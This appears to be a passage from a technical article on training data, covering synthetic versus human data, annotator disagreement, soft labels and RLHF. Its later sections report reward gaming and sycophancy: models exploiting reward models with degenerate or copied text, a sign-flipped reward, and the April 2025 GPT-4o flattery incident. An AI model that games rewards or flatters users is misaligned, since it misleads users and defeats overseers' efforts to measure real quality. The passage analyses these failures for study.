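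They also estimated how many synthetic examples would bring the same improvement as 200 human ones. For WANLI the average was about 17,700, or 88 per human example, so human examples would be more cost-effective there unless they cost more than 88 times as much. For FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the ratio was about six. These are rough extrapolations from fitted curves. WANLI's "human" examples are also mostly GPT-3 drafts labeled by workers, so much of their benefit may come from human judgment rather than human writing.

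More recent results also suggest that a small human contribution can help a lot if it adds variety. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) combined requests written by people with answers written by models. Training on this mixture worked better than using leading datasets in which models wrote both the requests and the answers. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), synthetic examples were about as useful as human-labelled ones when there were few of either, but adding more synthetic examples soon stopped helping because they were too alike.

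Synthetic data can still be better value for money. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared preference data, which records which of two answers was judged better, and found that synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where it tested both. But adding more synthetic data stopped helping well before $1,000. Human data kept improving the models, and at about $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three. One small model generated all the synthetic data and another judged it, so a more varied source might have kept helping for longer.

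For pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the best mixtures contain mostly ordinary text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) got its best results with about 30% synthetic text when that text consisted of web pages a model had rephrased in a high-quality style. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share of synthetic text was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. Its explanation is that real text is better, but each repetition of it helps less, so adding synthetic text eventually helps more than repeating the real text again.

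*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) trained small language models partly on text from DistilGPT-2, a weak older model. Models that received a fixed share of synthetic text throughout training remained worse than models trained only on real text. Using the synthetic text first and real text afterwards removed much of this gap, unless the synthetic text was too poor.

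The worst case is a model that trains repeatedly on its own output with no new human text, which can lead to model collapse. Rare cases are among the first affected, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). Suppose one example in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and each new model learns from 1,000 examples written by the last. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, there is a 37% chance that the disease will be missing from the first new set and about an 84% chance that it will be gone by the tenth. Once it is gone, no later model can bring it back, however much text it generates.

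Fresh human data can restore what a model loses when it is trained repeatedly on AI-generated data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested this with medical text and images. Making real data 25% to 75% of each round's training set reduced the damage, but adding more synthetic data did not prevent it. Developers may also be able to avoid collapse by filtering out poor and repetitive text and by using several different models to generate the data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends both, along with adding human data.

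## Disagreement that is not error

Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and confident learning all look for one correct label and treat every other answer as a mistake. They rely on premise 5, that disagreement is error. The premise holds for a smudged word, but people can disagree about a label for at least four reasons:

- Slips. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of an annotator who marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true the first time and false the second.
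- Ambiguous items. In an example from Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent". Annotators have to say whether that means yes or no.
- Vague instructions. A specialist quoted in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) recalls that annotators had to decide which pedestrians were "relevant", but the guidelines never strictly defined the word.
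- Differences of value or experience. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe a study of gang-related tweets. Annotators from the communities concerned drew on their own lives, and labelled aggression differently from graduate students.

If five workers split three to two on an item of each kind, majority voting keeps the label with three votes and drops the other in all four cases. But the slip should be handled by collecting more votes, and the pedestrian case by writing a better definition. More votes from graduate students would only make the students' reading of the tweets look more certain.

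### Information or poor measurement?

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that a developer can learn something about an item from disagreement over it. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Another sentence said that antibiotics were in short supply in World War II, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. The workers split between "treats" and "prevents" for this sentence, and a strict reader might say that it states neither.

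In one batch, all 13 answers for one sentence were "symptom", while the 12 answers for the next were spread over five options, and the most common, "other", received four. Labeling each sentence with its most common answer makes the two labels look equally certain. Aroyo and Welty would give the clear sentence more weight in both training and testing.

They also argued that detailed guidelines can hide disagreement without improving the labels. One set, which took more than a year to write, told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, annotators would label Monica Lewinsky as being in the capital when a sentence said she had come "here" to escape the chaos in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree on a label that contradicts the natural reading.

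Plank argues that some differences between labels are errors but many are "human label variation", in which more than one answer is plausible. Plank cites a study of language inference that found such variation in at least 20% of its data. Aroyo and Welty make a stronger claim, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Their evidence doesn't support this, and some facts, such as the position of Venus, don't depend on what people vote for.

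The opposing view is that most disagreement comes from poor measurement and that better instructions would remove it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for this view in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss's kappa, in the last column, is a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators.

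| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, and a short definition removed none. The first group answered a question about their own feelings and the third answered one about a rulebook, so this doesn't show that the first group made mistakes. Röttger and colleagues think both kinds of data are useful, the first for studying opinions and the second for enforcing a policy. They object to datasets whose creators never decided which kind they wanted.

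High agreement therefore can't settle the dispute. A developer can learn more by changing one thing at a time and seeing what happens to the split:

| Source of disagreement | The same people answer again | More people answer | The instructions become more detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Some answers change at random | The right answer pulls ahead | Little changes |
| Ambiguous item | Some answers change | The split remains | The split remains, unless a rule picks one reading |
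| Vague instructions | Most answers stay the same | The split remains | The split shrinks |
| Values or experience | Most answers stay the same | The split depends on who they are | The split shrinks if people apply the rule instead of their own view |

The last two rows can look alike, so it also helps to ask people whether they think the new rule is right. (Opinions can change between sessions too, which makes the first test imperfect.)

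*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which disagreement about language inference persisted as researchers collected more ratings, so careless mistakes alone can't explain it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two sets of preference comparisons, and that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

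A low rate of complete disagreement among annotators is weak evidence that their guidelines are clear. In one study, five people labelled each item using guidelines that had been refined on about 50 pilot items, and all five gave different labels only about 1% of the time. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) interprets this as a sign that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. But five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time, and a vague word in the guidelines usually splits people into two groups rather than five.

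### Splitting the variation into parts

Chew and colleagues borrowed a method from survey research to estimate how much each source contributes. They describe the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the shared reading of the item, and $\delta_{ij}$ is how far this annotator's reading departs from it. $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ represents the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers temporary circumstances, such as tiredness. Vague instructions have no separate term, so a developer has to vary the instructions to measure their effect, as Röttger and colleagues did.

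Chew and colleagues applied this to 500 sentence pairs from a language inference dataset. Four annotators had labelled each pair and explained their answers. Two months later the same four judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

The results depended on what counted as an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When it meant giving a label that the annotator later rejected, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for items). Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, though that figure is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguity from the labels. But annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, standing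 by readings that others did not share.

A third analysis looked at who accepted whose labels. Of the variance that the model assigned to items and people, 49% came from differences between judges, 40% from items and 10% from particular pairs of labeller and judge. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but the evidence seems more mixed. By their criterion, variation between labellers and between pairs should far exceed variation between items, but it was much smaller. There were only four judges, and some may simply have been stricter than others.

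### Soft labels

A developer who thinks that disagreement carries information can train on it. A soft label records the share of workers who chose each class. If 7 of 10 workers see a cat in a blurry picture and 3 see a dog, the soft label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, while a majority vote gives the hard label "cat". Training then minimises the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_c p_c \ln q_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of workers who chose class *c* and $q_c$ is the model's probability for that class. With a hard label, $p_c$ is 1 for the winning class and 0 for the rest. Compare a cautious model with a confident one:

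| Model's probability of "cat" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The confident model scores better than the cautious one against the hard label but worse against the soft label. The soft-label loss is lowest when the model's probability for each label matches the share of workers who chose it.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tested this on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They collected 511,400 judgments on Mechanical Turk, about 51 per image, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. They then trained eight kinds of neural network on these images, once with soft labels and once with ordinary labels.

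Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On less familiar pictures, with zebras among the horses and gazelles among the deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The gains were small, but every network improved on every test set. The networks were also much less confident when they were wrong, and cross-entropy on the less familiar pictures fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

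Peterson and colleagues also tried adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to mislead a network. After a simple attack, average accuracy was about 25% for networks tuned on soft labels and 21% for those tuned on hard ones. Five of the eight networks did better with soft labels and two did slightly worse. A stronger attack cut accuracy to 1% with soft labels and 0% with hard ones. Soft labels are therefore no real defence, although the loss rose more slowly in networks tuned on them.

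Part of the benefit of soft labels may come from learning that cats generally look like dogs. When the researchers gave every image in a category the same averaged soft label, at least two of the networks predicted new images slightly better than with a separate soft label for each image. Such averages need far fewer judgments.

A soft label records how many people chose each answer, but not who they were or why they chose it, so a slip counts as much as a considered opinion. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that vote shares preserve how common each label is but lose the patterns of individual annotators.

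### Predicting each annotator

Davani and colleagues preserved each annotator's labeling patterns by giving BERT a separate output layer for each person. Each layer learns from one annotator's labels, and all the layers share the rest of the network, which learns from everyone's. For a new post, the model predicts every annotator's label, and the developer can take a vote among the predictions.

One study tested a model that predicts each annotator's answer, using 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. About three annotators saw each post, so two posts containing the same phrase could get opposite majority labels because different people had labelled them. Predicting all 18 answers for every post makes the result depend less on who happened to label it.

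The new model matched the majority labels better than a model trained on them directly, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. It raised fewer false alarms but caught only 60% of the hateful posts, against 69%, so a moderator who mainly wants to catch hateful posts might prefer the other model or a lower threshold. Results were mixed for six emotions in Reddit comments, partly because some annotators had labelled too few comments for their output layers to learn much. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree.

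The clearer gain was in predicting when people would disagree. The spread of the predicted answers matched the annotators' real disagreement better than the ordinary model's confidence did. A platform could use that spread to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

### Who is in the crowd

If annotators differ in stable ways, the label depends partly on whom the developer hires. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. In another study they cite, people in eight countries disagreed widely about how harmful sexually explicit language is but agreed that support for mass murder was very harmful.

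The same problem arises in safety tests for chatbots. *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides many safety ratings for each item and details about the raters, so developers can compare groups of raters. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), annotators judged whether a response enabled harm or illegal acts in a particular country's legal and social context. Partners in Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh recruited local volunteers.

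However, demographic groups are a crude guide to individuals. *Who and What?* (2026) found that annotators' attitudes to the post predicted their toxicity ratings more reliably than their demographics did. This is partly to be expected, since one of those attitudes was whether they thought the post should be removed.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a developer choose the crowd after collecting the labels. The developer fills twelve seats by specifying, for example, six women and six men. The system then:

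1. draws annotators from the dataset who fit the seats;
2. predicts how each would rate the new comment, from the comment's text, the annotator's groups and that person's past ratings;
3. averages the twelve predictions;
4. repeats this with many different juries and takes the median result.

Suppose 80% of a dataset's annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B, and that 30% of A and 80% of B would call a comment toxic. Then 40% of all annotators would call it toxic, so a majority vote will usually label it non-toxic. On a jury with six seats for each group, the expected share of jurors who would call it toxic is 55%.

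Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time. A standard model's predictions missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Giving the model the annotators' groups cut this error to 0.81. Jury learning, which also uses each annotator's identity, cut it to 0.61, so most of the improvement came from modeling differences within groups. The standard model was worst for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12 compared with 0.87 for White annotators. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60.

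The researchers then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-White people in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and these juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows how much the choice of jury matters, but not that the new classifications are better. The jurors' responses are also only predictions of what real people would say about a new comment, and nobody asks those people.

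### The price, and whose answer counts

Preserving disagreement in a dataset takes many labels per item. If 40% of a population would call a comment toxic, the share among five randomly chosen people has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With 50 people it is still 7 points. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and mention a study that recruited 641 annotators but covered only 15 examples.

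Workers on CIFAR-10H earned $1.50 for labeling 200 images, or about 38 cents for the 51 judgments on each image. That is roughly 40 times the base pay for CIFAR-10N's three labels per image. Peterson and colleagues found most of the uncertainty in about 30% of the images, so a developer could save money by collecting extra labels only where the first few disagree. Jury learning works with five labels per comment because the model learns about each annotator from their labels on other comments, but it requires personal details about every annotator in the dataset.

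However many labels are collected, someone still has to decide what the system should do when people disagree. A platform has to remove a comment or leave it up, even if 40% of people find it toxic and 60% do not. Under majority voting, the annotators who happened to take the job decide. In jury learning, the decision belongs to whoever chooses the jury's composition, and with detailed guidelines, it belongs to whoever writes them. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines at least let outsiders see the standard and dispute it, though they can leave out minority views if people who hold those views don't help write them.

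## Human preferences as feedback for language models

A company training a chatbot also has to decide what the system should do when people disagree. It usually asks people which of several answers they prefer, then trains the model to write answers they would choose. This depends on premise 6, that what people approve of is what the developer wants. The premise can fail even when people can judge the answers, because they may be in a hurry or enjoy being agreed with.

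### From comparisons to a trained model

Language models start by learning to predict the next word of ordinary text, which does not teach them to follow instructions. People can usually recognise a good summary, even though nobody can write down a formula for one.

OpenAI researchers first asked people to score answers from 1 to 10. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that even good labellers used the scale differently, and that scores drifted as the model's writing changed. Asking people which answer is best avoids most of these problems.

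Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used such comparisons to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The procedure is the standard form of RLHF:

1. Demonstrations. Labellers write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this.
2. Comparisons. The model writes several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and labellers rank them.
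3. Reward model. A second model learns to predict which answers labellers prefer.
4. Optimisation. The first model answers 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody labels anything at this stage.

The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a labeller will prefer answer A to answer B:

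$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one summary of a post a score of 1.2 and another a score of 0.2. The formula uses only the difference, 1, and gives a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the first. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. It is 0.31 if the labeller picks the first summary and 1.31 if they pick the second.

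Training then pushes the scores towards the labeller's choice, and the size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the other choice. The push is 0.27 if the labeller picks the first summary and 0.73 if they pick the second. If 73 out of 100 labellers pick the first summary, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the difference between the scores stays at 1. The scores therefore reflect how many people prefer an answer, much as a soft label does, and not how much better they think it is.

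InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare from one reading of the prompt, but those pairs are closely related. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together.

Optimisation does not simply maximise the score. The model's reward for giving answer *y* to prompt *x* is

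$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that it gave before optimisation, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β = 0.05, making an answer 20 times as likely as before costs 0.15 points. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. Without it, a model that Ziegler and colleagues were training to write cheerful text produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the scoring program rated highly.

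### Learning to copy

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which learned simple matters of style well. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its "positive and happy" continuations of a story to the original model's 88% of the time.

Training a model to summarize went less well. Labellers from the company Scale AI chose the best of four summaries about 60,000 times each for Reddit posts and news articles. They preferred the resulting model's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of its sentences straight from the source text for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers slightly preferred an even simpler method, which was to copy the first three sentences.

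The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Sentences copied from an article are usually accurate, so labellers could work quickly by mainly checking whether a sentence appeared in the article. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had judged something other than the quality the researchers intended.

It was sensible, though, for the labellers to prefer a dull but accurate copy to a fluent but false summary. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts from each model, 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries and 11 from one trained on those summaries and then on comparisons.

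New comparisons arrived continuously while the model trained, so by the time anyone identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. In another run, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the mistake rewarded the model for producing it, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets Toyota workers stop the assembly line.

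### Working with the labellers

A year later, much of the same team tried summaries again. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and changed how they worked with labellers:

- They compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions.
- They hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and kept people who passed a paid trial for speed and agreement with the researchers.
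- Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to say before they read the post, which exposed ambiguous wording.
- Pay was hourly, whatever the number of comparisons.
- Comparisons went out in large batches, with time to check the answers before training.
- Labellers could ask questions in a shared chatroom and got regular feedback, and the researchers dismissed the weakest.

Agreement between labellers and researchers rose sharply. The raw percentages are not comparable, because the 2019 labellers chose among four summaries and the 2020 labellers between two. Correcting for chance agreement of 25% and 50% gives a rough kappa for each. (The 2019 paper gives two different figures for labellers and researchers, hence the ranges.)

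| Reddit summaries | Labellers and researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 38% to 46%, kappa 0.17 to 0.28 | 61%, kappa 0.48 |
| 2020, better of two | 77%, kappa 0.54 | 73%, kappa 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, so the task had probably not become much easier. But the labellers now judged summaries the way the researchers did.

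Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, it was about 70%, or about 65% after correcting for its longer summaries. This model copied no more from the posts than a model of the same size trained by imitation.

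Better supervision of the labellers does not explain all of the improvement. The new models were larger, and so presumably better at paraphrasing without inventing things. They also started from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. In the 2019 study, that starting point alone had cut the share of copied sentences on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%.

But neither change explains why labellers stopped favouring copied text. In 2019 they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple copying did poorly with them. Copying the start of a post requires no model, so model size cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the two studies that recruitment, instructions and monitoring changed what people approved, although the second study also limited summary length.

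On news articles, the 2020 labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the official summaries. The researchers reread the 20 of 143 cases where that preference was strongest and found that the labellers had good reasons. Thirteen of the official summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. Some of the choices that looked lazy in 2019 may therefore have been fair judgements of bad summaries.

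The experiment also does not show that comparisons are better value for money than demonstrations. Reddit users had written the human summaries under their own posts, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. A fair test would have had labellers spend the same time writing summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford this.

They also tried optimising harder against an earlier reward model. Labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, while the predicted approval kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. A reward model estimates approval from a limited set of summaries, so a model optimised against it for long enough will produce text that it scores too highly.

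### InstructGPT

InstructGPT had to handle a wider range of tasks than summarising, since it responded to whatever OpenAI's customers typed, from story ideas to questions about code. About 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test, supplied its demonstrations and comparisons.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's, although that model had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

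Human approval is a weak test of a model trained to win it, particularly when the judges also supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that such a test shows only that the model fits its labellers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired other labellers, who had supplied no training data, and found that they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers. Reward models also predicted the choices of labellers outside their training set 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers in it. However, both groups of labellers were hired through the same companies, and Ouyang and colleagues say that the model reflects the preferences of its labellers and researchers more than any wider set of human values.

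More specific measures also improved, which is better evidence for premise 6. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It was not significantly less biased, and it did worse on some standard tests until the researchers mixed ordinary text back into the training.

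Labellers' judgements also depended on OpenAI's instructions. During training, they put helpfulness to the user first, even when the request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers wrote that these were the qualities they really cared about.

### Random errors in preferences

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and each labeller independently found it with probability *p*, then *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.726, so *p* is about 0.84. On those assumptions, each labeller would have judged about one comparison in six incorrectly.

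Such errors do little harm until they are very common. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using a large reward model whose choices they treated as correct. A smaller model wrote pairs of answers, and the reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers reversed a set share of these choices before training the smaller model on them, then measured how often its new answers beat those it gave before training.

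They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It does this by using β ln(π/π₀), the penalty term from the reward formula above, as the answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

When fewer than 30% of the comparisons were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The model still won more than half the time when 45% of the comparisons were wrong, and fell below half only when the comparisons were random. The often-repeated finding that ten points of noise can reduce performance by 30 points applies only when more than 40% of comparisons are wrong.

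This pattern resembles the inverse-square law for noisy labels, under which noise greatly increases the number of labels needed only as the error rate nears one half. It also fits the work of Stiennon and colleagues, who usually bought one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, even though taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Leaving out the labellers with poorer agreement did not improve their reward model, and even low-confidence answers were worth keeping.

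Gao and colleagues also tried making errors more common when two answers were nearly equal in quality, and found about the same harm at the same error rate. But none of their errors favoured a particular kind of answer, so the type of error may still matter.

### Correcting for reversed comparisons

A developer who knows the error rate can correct the loss, as with ordinary labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for comparisons, and its method won significantly more often than plain DPO and than a common remedy that softens every label by the same amount. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, object that nobody knows the error rate of a real dataset. They use a different loss, which for an assumed error rate *e* amounts to

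$$L = -\ln\bigl[(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)\bigr]$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice. This is the probability of the recorded choice if a share *e* of choices get reversed. It is also REALM's formula for two possible labels, written with an error rate in place of a reliability score.

The two corrections treat individual comparisons very differently. The table shows how hard one comparison pushes the model towards the labeller's choice, assuming 20% errors:

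| Model's probability for the labeller's choice | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.31 | 0.06 |

Robust DPO amplifies the push from every comparison and relies on the errors cancelling out on average. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and 20% of comparisons are wrong. Each correct comparison pushes that probability up with a weight of 0.43, and each wrong one pushes it down with a weight of 1.23. The average push is 0.10 upward, the same as with clean data. The other loss nearly ignores any comparison that strongly contradicts the model, which limits the harm from labellers' mistakes but also makes the model's own mistakes harder to correct.

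Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still has the right optimum if the developer overestimates the noise, and report that it outperformed earlier methods. The proof assumes that every comparison has one right answer. If 60% of people honestly prefer one answer and 40% the other, a developer who assumes 40% errors will train the model as if everyone preferred the first. This is a more technical form of premise 5. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, pure error explained only a minority of the disagreements, so much of the estimated "noise" may come from people who want different things.

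All of this assumes one error rate for the whole dataset, although people surely make more mistakes when comparing two long, difficult answers than two short ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the same loss with a separate error rate for each comparison. A small model estimates this rate from the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the language model already rates them. The two models are trained in turn. If the estimated rate exceeds one half, the language model is trained on the opposite preference.

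This method identifies hard comparisons but not labellers who consistently favour one kind of answer, because its estimate is the same whichever answer the labeller chose. It can give less weight to comparisons between a long answer and a short one, but it cannot represent people choosing the long answer because it is long.

### Length and flattery

A slight lean in people's choices can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose two answers are equally good and at first equally likely, but one flatters the user, and labellers choose it 52.5% of the time. The reward model will score it 0.10 higher. In the ideal solution to the optimisation problem, each answer's starting probability gets multiplied by

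$$e^{\,r/\beta}$$

and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used, the flattering answer ends up e² or 7.4 times as likely as the other. The model flatters 88% of the time because 2.5 people in a hundred leaned that way. Real training usually stops short of this solution, but it heads in the same direction.

Careless labellers without such a bias would have split evenly, so optimisation would have had nothing to magnify. Collecting more comparisons measures a bias more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

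Length is the best-documented case in the summarisation work. Labellers favoured longer summaries, the model learned to write them, and length explained about a third of the larger feedback model's advantage over imitation. Some of this preference was reasonable, because a longer summary can hold more of the post, but the reward model exaggerated it. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time. Across improvements of all kinds, the rates were close, at 84.1% for people and 82.8% for the reward model.

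OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, praising bad ideas and endorsing their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The new model did well on the company's usual tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company did not determine how much each change contributed.

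A thumbs-up is about as direct a measure of approval as a developer can get, because it comes from the person who wanted the answer rather than a contractor guessing what that person wanted. But users give it right after reading the answer, when someone who has been told that their business plan is brilliant has not yet tried it. Developers can at least ask labellers, who have no stake in the plan, to mark flattery down. In this case, user approval ratings indicated that the update was an improvement, but the testers' vaguer concerns were correct.

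### Are the answers preferences at all?

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many responses in preference datasets express no preference at all. They draw on research into opinion surveys, where people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Political scientists call such responses non-attitudes, meaning that people had no opinion and answered only because the form had a box to fill in.

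By their account, feedback is valid under three conditions:

- annotators share an understanding of what they are judging;
- they hold views that persist over time and in different contexts;
- the task records those views without distorting them.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons in which one answer is clearly better meet these conditions. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

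In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful requests are, someone gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rewording of the same request. Across three pairs of requests that researchers considered equivalent, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

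They also classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and called 25 of them (57%) non-attitudes. But they had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% does not estimate the rate in preference data generally. Both datasets also use scores out of 100, a kind of rating that Ziegler and colleagues gave up because people could not give it consistently. People may well be more consistent when choosing between two answers.

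The paper's most alarming result is that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. In the test described in its appendix, the researchers drew many five-person panels from the whole group and from its more consistent half. The majority judgment differed between the two on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or 11%. When they compared the whole group with its less consistent half, the judgment differed on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure seems to come from adding the two counts together.

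The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who finds every prompt on a theme equally harmful counts as consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild prompts from graphic ones may not. This could help explain why the "consistent" half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, since they may have been stricter about whole topics rather than surer of their views.

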